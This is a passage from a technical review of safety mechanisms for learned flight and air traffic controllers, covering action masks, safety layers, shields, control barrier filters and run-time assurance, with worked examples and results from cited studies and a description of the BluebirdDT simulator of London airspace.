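| 10° left | 2.4 miles | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| None | 1.5 miles | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 10° right | 5.2 miles | 1 | 24% | 60% |
| 20° right | 8.6 miles | 1 | 6% | 15% |

The three permitted turns originally had a combined probability of 40%, so the software divides each by 0.4.

This mask depends on accurate distance predictions. The most likely choice, 10 degrees right, clears the minimum by just 0.2 miles, so if the predicted distance were 0.3 miles too high, the turn would cause a loss of separation. If the designer adds a one-mile buffer, only the two 20-degree turns remain, with probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%. Other rules need no prediction. To enforce a minimum of 60 seconds between instructions, the software only has to time the gap and block every action except doing nothing until 60 seconds have passed.

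### Safety layers

A policy that outputs a continuous command, such as an elevator angle, has infinitely many possible actions, so software can't check them one by one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead correct the policy's command with a short calculation, which they call a safety layer. It relies on a learned model of how an action changes some measured quantity $c$, such as a temperature or a distance, over one time step:

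$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^{T}a$$

A neural network learns the sensitivities $g(s)$ from records of past actions, which can be entirely random. If the policy's action $a_\pi$ would take $c$ above its limit $C$, the layer makes the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit:

$$a^*=a_\pi-\lambda^*g(s),\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^{T}a_\pi-C}{g(s)^{T}g(s)}\right)$$

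Suppose the load factor is 2.2, its limit is 2.5, and each degree of nose-up elevator adds 0.1 at the next step. A command of 5 degrees would raise the load factor to 2.7, which is 0.2 over the limit. The formula gives $\lambda^*=0.2/0.01=20$, so the layer reduces the command by $20\times0.1=2$ degrees. The resulting 3-degree command raises the load factor to exactly 2.5.

In simulations by Dalal and colleagues, an object had to stay inside a bounded region. The learner with the safety layer never broke a constraint during training and learned faster than the same method without it. But the formula applies only when at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. An aircraft between two others may need two corrections at once, because turning away from one can bring it too close to the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest replacing the two distances with a single quantity, the smaller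 of the two, but leave combinations of more than a few constraints for future work.

### Shields

A shield uses a model of what can happen after an action, including later steps. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present software that builds one from a Markov decision process and a rule in temporal logic. For every state and action, it calculates the risk of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

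$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{\min}(s')$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of a breach from the next state. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold $\delta$. A pre-shield masks the actions above this threshold before the policy chooses. A post-shield checks the action after the policy chooses and replaces it if it is too risky, for example with the least risky one.

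The threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole flight. A shield with $\delta=0.01$ lets a policy take an action with an immediate 1% risk at each of 300 steps, which gives a 95% chance of at least one breach. A designer who wants a limit for the whole flight must set a much lower threshold or make the shield track the risk already taken.

The designer can leave out of the model anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as fuel when the rule is about separation, and can treat other agents as adversaries to get a worst-case guarantee. Even so, the model can become huge. If a sector of 100 by 100 miles is divided into one-mile squares, two aircraft at one level with 36 possible headings each have about 130 billion joint states. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state, which they say restricts it to small problems. They demonstrated it on small grids, including one where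 an agent had to avoid an adversary. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

| Device | Information it needs | Rules it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Limits and sometimes the previous command | Size and rate of change of a command |
| Action mask | A check for each action in the present situation | Any rule the check covers, for a finite list of actions |
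| Safety layer | Sensitivity of each safety quantity to the action | Limits on quantities that respond within a step or so |
| Shield | A model of possible futures | Limits on states, and rules about order and time |

### Effects on learning

Masking forbidden actions reduces the number of unsafe trials, because the policy does not have to try those actions and be penalized to learn to avoid them. It can use its training to compare permitted actions instead.

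However, the training method has to account for the restriction. PPO uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. In the example above, if the software records the masked probability of turning 10 degrees right as 60% but later recalculates it without the mask as 24%, the ratio is 0.4. PPO then treats the action as much less likely than before, even though the policy hasn't changed.

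Replacing actions causes a different problem. Suppose the policy chooses to keep its heading, a post-shield turns the aircraft 10 degrees right instead, and the flight goes well. If training credits the policy's choice, the policy becomes more likely to keep its heading. This is consistent as long as the shield always makes the same replacement, but the policy learns something false about the aircraft itself. The method has to credit the turn to learn its effect. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrected actions can bias learning in this way.

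A controller that keeps learning in flight can counteract its own safety filter. When the filter limits a drone's roll command, the drone rolls less than expected, and the controller may respond by commanding more roll. The design in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) removes the filter's effect from the error that drives learning, so the controller does not compensate for it.

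A policy can also come to depend on the restriction. In the heading example, the policy gives 60% of its probability to forbidden headings. The mask prevents it from trying them, so training does little to lower that probability. If the mask stopped working, for instance after a surveillance data failure, the policy would choose a forbidden heading 60% of the time in that situation. One remedy is to penalise the policy for preferring forbidden actions. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, cites methods by Hou and colleagues that teach a policy to avoid such actions, so that it still performs well without the mask.

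### When no action is left

Sometimes a mask forbids every action. If the five headings gave predicted distances of 3.0, 1.2, 2.0, 4.1 and 4.6 miles, none would satisfy the 5-mile rule, and the formula for the new probabilities would divide by zero. The designer has to decide in advance what happens in this case. Pranger and Könighofer's software permits only the least risky actions, which here would mean the turn that gives 4.6 miles. The system could instead hand control to a human or to a separate emergency procedure.

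Two rules can also combine to mask every action. If one rule requires 60 seconds between instructions, the only action it permits 30 seconds after an instruction is to do nothing, while the separation rule may permit only a turn. The separation rule then has to take priority, as it does over a budget for instructions.

Checking only the next step makes empty masks more likely. When two aircraft fly head-on, each at 480 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 1.6 miles in a six-second step. A one-step check therefore first predicts a breach when they are less than 6.6 miles apart. By then, under six seconds remain, and no ordinary clearance can prevent the breach. Every earlier action passed the check, including those that made the breach unavoidable. To prevent this, the mask must also forbid actions that lead to non-viable states, from which the rules can no longer be kept.

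### A shield for hypersonic flight

Rastgoftar calculated such a mask for a simulated hypersonic aircraft cruising at 35,000 metres and 2,500 metres per second, about eight times the speed of sound (Mach 8). The aircraft must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15 and within limits on air pressure, structural load and heating. A check that looks only one step ahead could permit an action that leaves the aircraft just above Mach 4 but slowing too quickly to stay above that limit.

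The calculation divides the possible combinations of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into about 10,000 cells. Each of the policy's 20 actions combines one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. The program calculates where every action leads from one representative point in each cell, then works backwards to delete the cells that are not viable. In each remaining cell, the mask permits between 1 and 20 actions.

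The policy then learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each cell. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A(s')}Q(s',a')$$

where $A(s')$ contains only the actions permitted in the next cell. This restriction matters because the policy never tries forbidden actions, so their estimates stay at the starting value. If that value were 0 and every permitted action were worth minus 40, an unrestricted maximum would use the 0 and make the next cell look far too good.

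The paper plots one flight, which began with too steep a flight-path angle, levelled out, settled near the cruise condition and broke none of the strict limits. One flight isn't enough to judge how reliable the method is. The model is also heavily simplified. It treats the aircraft as a point moving in a vertical plane, with no turns, no bending and no delay between commanding an angle of attack and reaching it. Rastgoftar leaves the treatment of uncertainty to future work.

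The guarantee also applies to the grid of cells, not directly to the aircraft. The grid divides four quantities into ten thousand cells, an average of only ten divisions per quantity. The same action may lead to different places from different points in a cell. If one step moves the aircraft less than the width of a cell, the calculation can also show it staying in place, and keep the cell even though the aircraft is drifting towards a limit. The training procedure still includes a reset for when strict limits are broken, which an exact guarantee would make unnecessary.

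### Aircraft among thunderstorms

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a mask, a learned correction and a Lagrange multiplier. In the simulation, aircraft fly at 400 knots through an area of 200 by 200 nautical miles while storms 10 to 25 miles in radius move across it. Each aircraft can turn by up to 30 degrees every 12 seconds.

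A set of rules labels each of 12 heading ranges as unsafe, safe and roughly towards the exit, or safe but not towards the exit. Before the policy starts learning, a separate neural network learns to apply these labels, which act as a mask, to continuous headings. It changes an unsafe heading to the nearest safe one, keeps a safe heading that points roughly towards the exit, and penalises a safe heading that does not. The software stores the corrected action for training, so the policy learns from the command the aircraft received.

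Pang and colleagues report over 99% safe separation, compared with 82% for a baseline planner that searches a tree of possible routes. Their detailed results for eight aircraft, from 100 runs per method, show where the improvement came from.

| Method | Loss of separation between aircraft | Too close to a storm | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-tree planner | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Earlier learning method | 1% | 15% | 84% |
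| New learning method, no filter | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| New learning method with filter | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Most of the gain over the planner came from the new learning method, which kept the aircraft apart in every run even without the filter. Adding the filter cut the number of runs with storm breaches from 5 to 1, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The evidence that the filter helped during training is stronger. The rate of breaches fell below 1% after 3,000 episodes with the filter and stayed there. Without it, the rate took 4,000 episodes to fall that far and sometimes rose above 1% later.

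The filter does not guarantee safety, because it is a neural network that only approximates the mask. During training, the software adds random exploration after the filter, which can make a safe heading unsafe. Position errors weakened the protection further. When the typical error per step was half the distance flown, 1.5% of runs had a loss of separation between aircraft and 3% came too close to a storm. When the error equalled the full distance, these figures rose to 7.5% and 17.5%, and only 75% of runs succeeded.

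Pang and colleagues also tested up to 45 aircraft, 99% of which reached their exits. But they enlarged the airspace to 600 by 600 miles, which gives each aircraft 8,000 square miles, compared with 5,000 in the eight-aircraft test. The result therefore shows that the method can handle more aircraft, but not that it can handle denser traffic. In the simulation, all aircraft fly at one level, share their positions every second and have exact data on the storms' tracks. Each aircraft sets its own heading, so the simulation leaves out the radio calls, delays and workload that would arise if a controller had to issue each turn.

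### Learning to fly a Cessna within limits

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control* (Delft University of Technology, 2020), Feith tested a safety layer on a controller that learns to fly from scratch while in the air. The simulated aircraft was a Cessna Citation, a small business jet. As it flies, the controller builds a simple model of how the elevator affects the aircraft, and the safety layer uses this model to predict the aircraft's state about 0.2 seconds ahead.

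If the prediction breaks a limit, the layer discards the new command and instead adjusts the previous one by moving the elevator 0.2 degrees in the direction that should bring the aircraft back within the limit. This step is fixed, whereas the projection of Dalal and colleagues makes the smallest sufficient change. When several limits are at risk, the layer protects load factor first, then pitch rate, angle of attack, speed and altitude. An aircraft that is too low therefore can't pull up hard enough to overload its wings. Each intervention also trains the policy to imitate the corrected command, which reduces its dependence on the layer.

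Feith compared the controller with and without the layer on a task that required following a changing altitude, using 54 combinations of learning settings and 100 runs of each. The layer reduced the number of failed runs from 3,165 to 329 out of 5,400. It helped most at the three lowest learning rates, where failures fell from 2,378 to 3 out of 2,700 because the layer kept the aircraft within its limits long enough for the policy to learn. At the two highest rates, 325 of 1,800 runs still failed with the layer, many because numerical errors produced extreme elevator commands.

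Among successful runs at low learning rates, the controller tracked its target about 15% better without the layer. However, the layer did not impair adaptation. When Feith halved the elevator's effectiveness in mid-flight in a separate test, the controller recovered both with and without the layer. All the tests involved only pitch, assumed perfect measurements and used limits set in advance, although damage can change an aircraft's real limits.

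*Constraint Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aeroelastic Aircraft* (Kostelac, 2025), a later Delft thesis, applies the restriction only during training. The task is to move a flap so that a flexible wing stays steady in gusts. Two predictive controllers, which choose commands by simulating their effects, calculate a lower and an upper bound on the flap command for the best and worst expected gusts. The policy learns to choose a command within these bounds. The bounds take too much computation to calculate in flight, so after training the policy interpolates between commands it learned in similar situations.

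This is safe only if any command between the two bounds produces a motion between the motions that the bounds themselves produce. Kostelac proves this for the wing's height and pitch over two one-millisecond steps, but notes that it does not automatically hold for every part of the state. In simulation, the combined controller handled gusts better than either method alone and needed less computation in flight. The model includes only vertical gusts, and training uses gusts that the predictive controllers know in advance. Once the bounds are removed, safety depends on each new situation being close enough to one from training.

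## Filters that correct a trained controller in operation

Kostelac removes the restriction before flight, whereas run-time assurance keeps a trusted check between the policy and the aircraft throughout the flight. Engineers have to verify only this check and can treat the policy as an untrusted component that might output anything.

### Monitor, backup and switching rule

The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command. A monitor predicts where that command would lead. If the result is unacceptable, a backup controller takes over. It is simpler and usually less efficient, but it can bring the aircraft into a condition that it can hold indefinitely. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the basic switching rule. With $u_\pi$ as the policy's command and $u_b$ as the backup's,

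$$u=\begin{cases}u_\pi & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S\\ u_b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The set $S$ must contain only states from which the backup can still keep every rule. A monitor that checked only whether the next state broke a rule would intervene too late, as a one-step action mask does. Engineers can define $S$ in advance with a formula, or have the monitor simulate the backup from each predicted state. A formula is quicker to evaluate, but it is hard to write one that isn't far too cautious.

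*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system, already used on some military jets, that prevents collisions with the ground. It intervenes only when it predicts an impact, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. This takes all control from the pilot at once, which is acceptable just above the ground but disruptive near an ordinary operating limit. A safety filter instead changes the command only as much as necessary.

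### The control barrier condition

Let $h$ be a function of the state that is zero or positive wherever the aircraft is safe. To stay safe, $h$ must not fall any further once it reaches zero. That requirement alone would let an aircraft arrive at the limit at full speed, so the control barrier condition also restricts how fast $h$ may fall beforehand:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

The closer the aircraft is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If $h$ falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Any other permitted motion keeps $h$ on or above that curve, so an aircraft that starts safe remains safe.

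To turn this into a filter, the designer needs to know how the command affects $h$. For many vehicles the equations of motion have the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the command. The chain rule then gives $\dot h=\nabla h\cdot f+(\nabla h\cdot g)\,u$, and the filter solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot f+(\nabla h\cdot g)\,u\ge-\alpha h$$

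If the policy's command meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, write $b=\nabla h\cdot g$ and let $a$ be the amount by which $\dot h+\alpha h$ falls below zero under the policy's command. The smallest sufficient correction is

$$u=u_\pi+\frac{a}{\|b\|^2}\,b^{T}$$

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues uses the same projection, but it limits a quantity's value at the next step, whereas this filter limits how fast the quantity approaches its bound.

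For the separation minimum, let $h=d-5$, where $d$ is the distance in nautical miles, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per minute. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 480 knots, close at 16 miles a minute, so $\dot h=-16$. The condition becomes $-16\ge-(d-5)$, or $d\ge21$. The filter must therefore start to act when the aircraft are 21 miles apart, one minute before they would breach the minimum. In general, it starts to act when the time to the breach, at the present closing rate, falls to $1/\alpha$. It would start at 13 miles with $\alpha=2$ and at 37 miles with $\alpha=0.5$.

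When the aircraft are less than 21 miles apart, the permitted closing rate falls with the distance between them, to 8 miles a minute at 13 miles and 1 mile a minute at 6 miles. If slowing down were their only option, each would have to slow to 240 knots at 13 miles and 30 knots at 6 miles, and no airliner can fly at 30 knots.

### Aircraft that turn instead of stopping

The aircraft would have to turn or climb, but a roll command must first bank the aircraft, and the bank must change its heading, before the closing rate changes. At the moment of the command, $\dot h$ is the same whichever way the aircraft rolls, so $b$ in the formula is zero and the filter cannot change $\dot h$ by correcting the command.

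Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, compared several remedies on a simulated aircraft that accepts commands for forward acceleration, pitch rate and roll rate. One is to make the barrier condition itself into a new barrier:

$$h_e=h+\frac{\dot h}{\gamma}$$

This extended barrier depends on velocity, so acceleration and pitch affect its rate of change immediately. When another aircraft approached from the right, the filter made the simulated aircraft speed up and climb out of the way. The filter failed at a geofence, a boundary around restricted airspace. The fence was a vertical plane, so the aircraft had to turn, but roll still had no immediate effect on $h_e$. The filter instead slowed the aircraft to a stop in front of the fence, which satisfies the formula, but an aeroplane cannot stop in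 flight.

A method called backstepping brings roll into the barrier. It first calculates the turn rate $R_s$ that would keep $h_e$ safe, then subtracts a term for the difference from the actual turn rate $R$:

$$h_b=h_e-\frac{(R_s-R)^2}{2\mu}$$

The turn rate depends on the bank angle, so the roll command now affects $\dot h_b$ and the filter can bank the aircraft. Since $h_b$ is never larger than $h_e$, keeping $h_b$ above zero also keeps the original distance, $h_e$, above zero. In a test with one other aircraft and two fences, the simulated aircraft sped up, climbed and turned left to avoid the traffic, then turned right to avoid the fences. It then kept flying parallel to the fence instead of returning to its route.

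Molnar and colleagues merged the three limits in that test into one function, a smooth approximation of the smallest margin:

$$h=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_i e^{-\kappa h_i}$$

With their setting of $\kappa$, the merged function's value can be up to 157 metres lower than the true smallest margin, which makes the filter more cautious. The merged function works only if the limits never require contradictory commands, and Molnar and colleagues call the general conditions for this an open problem. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for the minimum of several functions to be a valid barrier, and applies them to an aircraft with limited thrust, load factor and bank.

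Molnar and colleagues also placed their filter behind a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network flew a detailed model of the X-62A, a modified F-16, which engineers had fitted to flight data. It had to hold level flight at a given altitude, heading and speed. In the single encounter tested, the network's path led towards another aircraft. The filter altered the throttle, roll and load-factor commands, and the two aircraft passed safely, even though the filter used much simpler equations than the simulator. The proof assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, so the researchers had to tune the filter by hand to stay within the simulator's limits on quantities such as angle of attack and load factor.

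### Backup manoeuvres

A backup manoeuvre takes the aircraft's limits into account from the start. The filter counts a state as safe only if one particular manoeuvre, which the aircraft is able to fly, would keep every rule from there. Singletary and colleagues use a level turn of 180 degrees. The computer simulates this turn for a time $T$ and calculates

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(\varphi(\theta,x)\big),\ h_B\big(\varphi(T,x)\big)\Big\}$$

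where $\varphi(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of turning. The first term is the smallest margin along the way. The second is non-negative if the turn ends in a state that the backup can maintain. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), for example, the backup turn leads into a circle that the aircraft can keep flying.

The space this requires depends on the turn radius, which is $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$ for a level turn at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$. At 480 knots and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is 5.8 nautical miles. An airliner flying straight at a sector boundary would have to begin its turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling. A 60-degree bank would cut the radius to 1.9 nautical miles, but everyone on board would feel twice their normal weight.

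Calculating the smallest correction from $h_I$ requires its gradient, which is expensive for an aircraft model with many variables. Singletary and colleagues therefore blend the two commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)u_\pi+\lambda u_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h_I)}$$

Far from every limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot or policy has almost full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit, $\lambda$ rises gradually to 1, at which point the backup controller flies the aircraft. The aircraft can therefore keep flying along a boundary instead of turning back. Singletary and colleagues have flown this filter on the real X-62A, with a human pilot supplying the commands.

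### Wrong models and wrong measurements

These proofs apply to the equations in the filter, and the aircraft may behave differently. If the radar shows two aircraft half a mile further apart than they are, a filter set to 5 miles allows them to come within 4.5 miles. Suppose they are also closing 1 mile a minute faster than the filter calculates, because of a velocity error or a wind that the model leaves out. The true condition is then only $\dot h\ge-\alpha h-1$, so $h$ can settle at $-1/\alpha$, which is another mile inside the limit when $\alpha=1$. The designer can compensate for both errors by setting the filter to 6.5 miles. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 would halve the effect of the velocity error, but the filter would intervene only half a minute before a breach.

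Adding a margin works only if the designer knows how large the errors can get. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) instead uses a model that is learned from recorded motion and gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The filter keeps the policy's action only if the backup controller could then return the system to a known safe region with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$. The per-step allowances $\epsilon_t$ add up to the permitted risk for the whole run. If that risk is 1% over 300 steps, each step could be allowed about 0.0033%.

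Goodall's method also allows for random sensor noise and disturbances, but engineers have to supply the backup controller and its safe region, the size of the noise and a bound on the disturbances. The experiments used simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and did not include aircraft. A failed sensor or a gust outside the assumed range could still cause the filter to fail, so a hazard analysis has to cover the filter's inputs as well as its logic.

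### Needless interventions and lost performance

The simple distance barrier also intervenes when no correction is needed. Two aircraft flying in opposite directions at 480 knots on parallel tracks 8 miles apart never come closer than that, but the filter starts correcting them when they are 19.6 miles apart, because the distance between them is then shrinking at 14.6 miles a minute. The condition limits that rate but does not take into account that the distance will stop shrinking before the aircraft get too close.

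A better filter would intervene only when a command would take the system out of the largest possible set of viable states. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call this a perfect filter and prove that it need not reduce the final reward. They treat the filter as part of the environment. The best safe policy never triggers the filter, so it gets the same reward with or without it. No other policy can get more reward through the filter, because the filter turns every policy into a safe one. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment is therefore as good as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter remains in use.

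On simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered policies. For most aircraft, however, a perfect filter requires too much computation, because the amount grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A more conservative filter can block the best safe policy and lower the reward.

A filter can also disturb the motion a controller would otherwise produce. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a vehicle may circle endlessly, drift away without limit or come to rest in the wrong place. In their simulations of obstacle avoidance, tuning the controller and the filter together removed unwanted resting points. Their method covers only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes.

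Training the policy with its filter is a more general remedy. A policy trained without its filter may keep proposing commands that the filter blocks, making the vehicle oscillate. In *FAITH* (2026), the reward fell when the policy had not trained through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the override and the penalty for triggering it tripled one measure of a simulated quadrotor's state error.

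### How far policies come to rely on the filter

A policy can come to depend on a filter, as it can on an action mask. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with the filter on and off. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer to its target. These are the success rates for policies trained with PPO and a filter that simulates its backup:

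| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Whether a policy came to rely on the filter depended partly on chance. Each figure averages ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and some but not all of these runs produced a dependent policy.

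A policy can also rely on the filter for safety even if it succeeds about as often without it. In two-dimensional docking with a filter that used a formula for the safe set, policies trained without the penalty docked in 85% of runs with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke a safety limit in an average of 155 out of 230 steps. Policies trained with the penalty docked in 89% of unfiltered runs and broke a limit in about 1 step out of 703, taking three times as long because they kept to the speed limits.

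Recording the filter's corrected command as if the policy had chosen it worsened the results, and PPO policies trained this way never docked in that experiment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that methods such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's choices, must record the command the policy proposed.

Hamilton and colleagues found that policies trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, were consistently among the best. A filter is therefore not essential for learning safe behaviour in simulation, but it matters more where breaches during training would do real damage.

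*Safety Filtering While Training* describes a controller's reliance on its filter as harmless if the filter stays on, but a filter, like a mask, can fail in flight. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with both a barrier filter and a reward for meeting the barrier condition. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Removing the filter also removes its guarantee, so for an aircraft it makes more sense to train this way and leave the filter on.

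### When corrections for different pairs clash

With several aircraft, filters for different pairs can require incompatible turns, as can safety layers. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) study this problem for air taxis that fly on wings and so cannot stop in mid-air. For each pair, they calculate in advance the greatest minimum distance the two can keep if both cooperate, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The barrier is that distance minus the required separation. In flight, both aircraft solve the same problem to find the smallest joint correction, and each carries out its own part.

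Two simulated air taxis that started close to the edge of their safe set passed each other safely. With a third aircraft, every pair again started in a safe state, but the aircraft still came too close. Control engineers use the term "leaky corner" for such a state, where each constraint can be met separately but not all of them together. Finding these states exactly would require a joint calculation for all the aircraft, which soon becomes infeasible as their number grows.

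The layered method trains the policy to avoid conflicts with several aircraft at once and leaves the remaining encounters to the filter. Choi and colleagues calculate the range beyond which one aircraft can keep clear of another whatever the other does, which is 4,600 feet for a required separation of 2,200 feet. If only one other aircraft is within this range, the two can cooperate while the rest keep clear of the first. During training, an aircraft is therefore penalised only when at least two others are within range and closing in. In operation, the filter corrects each aircraft for its most urgent neighbour, the one with the lowest barrier value.

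Choi and colleagues leave the filter off for the first half of training because using it from the start could make the policy too conservative. They then turn it on and increase the required separation from zero to its full value.

They tested the method in two simulated scenarios over the San Francisco Bay Area, with 25 runs of each. Eight air taxis merge into a single corridor in the first scenario, and 16 fly along two crossing corridors in the second. A near-collision here means that air taxis are closer together than the required separation, and the table gives the percentage of recorded moments with a near-collision.

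| Training | Merge: travel time | Merge: near-collision | Intersection: travel time | Intersection: near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty (layered method) | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The layered method cut travel times by a third in both scenarios compared with training that ignored safety. At the intersection, the percentage of flight time spent in near-collisions was almost the same, so the shorter flights reduced the time each aircraft spent too close to others by about a third. Training with the filter but without the penalty also shortened flights, but it more than doubled the near-collision rate at the intersection. Those policies more often flew aircraft into groups of three or more, where the filter has no safety guarantee.

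The method also worked with more aircraft than it was trained on. After training with four simulated drones, it produced no near-collisions in simulations with eight, while a conventional barrier filter and a method that learns its own barrier each had near-collisions at about 9% of recorded moments. In a test with real hardware, three small drones finished their course in 13 seconds. They took 25 seconds when the filter was applied to a policy trained without it, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint and that drone had to go round again.

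Some near-collisions among the air taxis remained because the guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, and the manoeuvres of other aircraft can still interfere with each other. The method also works only in two dimensions, so it cannot separate aircraft by altitude.

All these filters assume a vehicle that can adjust its course continuously. For a traffic controller on the ground, constant corrections would soon exceed any limit on the number of instructions and would not ensure separation. The filter would instead have to choose among whole clearances and check that each one remains safe if no further clearance follows.

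## Tests in air traffic control

Developers tested most of the traffic policies described so far in simulators they had simplified to suit the learning method. A test resembles deployment only if it includes the conditions that make a real sector hard to control.

| Condition | What a test without it can miss |
|---|---|
| Control of heading, level and speed | A climb that solves one conflict and creates another higher up |
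| Wind | Aircraft that reach a crossing point earlier or later than planned |
| Slow pilot response | A turn that works only if the pilot starts it at once |
| Lost communication | A plan that stays safe only if a second instruction gets through |
| Limits on instructions | Constant small corrections that no radio channel could carry |
| Unseen scenarios | A policy that has learned its training traffic by heart |
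| Expert judgement | Faults that nobody has written a program to count |

The speed-control policy of Ghosh and colleagues cannot change heading or level, and the air taxis of Choi and colleagues fly in two dimensions. Pang and colleagues put all their aircraft at one level and leave out radio calls. The action-stacking study counts instructions, but its sector holds only two aircraft. Academic studies are stronger in testing on unseen traffic, as Murthy and colleagues and Li and colleagues both did. All these studies' results are scores and counts of breaches, not controllers' grades. Carvell and colleagues argue that researchers simplify the task to fit their chosen technology, and that this is a major reason why automating controllers' decisions still seems distant after more than fifty years of research.

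### The BluebirdDT digital twin

Pepper and colleagues built BluebirdDT, a digital twin of London's airspace. A digital twin is a simulation that draws its data from the real system it copies. BluebirdDT holds records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can also take in live traffic. A user chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft outside those sectors repeat their recorded flights. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, a motion model takes over, and a simple pilot program carries out the agent's clearances after a realistic delay. Researchers can also make this program misinterpret a clearance.

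Realistic simulation slows training, which gives researchers a practical reason to train on something simpler. BluebirdDT reaches 200 times real-time speed only in the simplest scenarios. It simulates a single real sector at about 50 times real-time speed, so 10,000 hours of traffic would take more than eight days.

The motion model starts from BADA, Eurocontrol's standard model of aircraft performance, which gives one fixed profile for each aircraft type. Pepper and colleagues replace BADA's values for speed, thrust and drag with values drawn from a model of recorded flights. They illustrate their checks with descents of the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in the London sectors, because descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict.

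Pepper and colleagues checked whether simulated descents vary as much as real ones by comparing how long aircraft took to reach the bottom of the descent. The simulated times would have to shift by an average of 31.8 seconds to match the real distribution. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most 15.8 percentage points between the simulated and real descents.

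In another check, the model made a single best prediction for each aircraft during one week in July 2019. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA, and its average error in airspeed was 17 knots, compared with 23. Despite this large improvement, an error of 566 feet a minute would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude after two minutes, exceeding the vertical separation minimum. A controller who relies on cleared levels, where the aircraft has to stop, is protected from such errors. Pepper and colleagues note that no detailed standards exist for digital twins in air traffic management, so nobody has defined how small the errors must be.

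For exercises from the NATS training college, BluebirdDT uses a separate motion model that imitates the college's own simulator. The researchers replayed trainees' clearances in both simulators and compared the aircraft's positions. College instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet would hardly affect which aircraft come into conflict. In all 31 practice exercises, the average errors were well below those limits. In the three exam exercises that Carvell and colleagues use for AI agents, the average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles and 10 to 37 feet. Up to 8% of the aircraft in an exercise exceeded a limit, and the researchers checked these by hand to make sure that they did not add or remove a conflict. The comparison does not measure how closely either simulator matches real flights.

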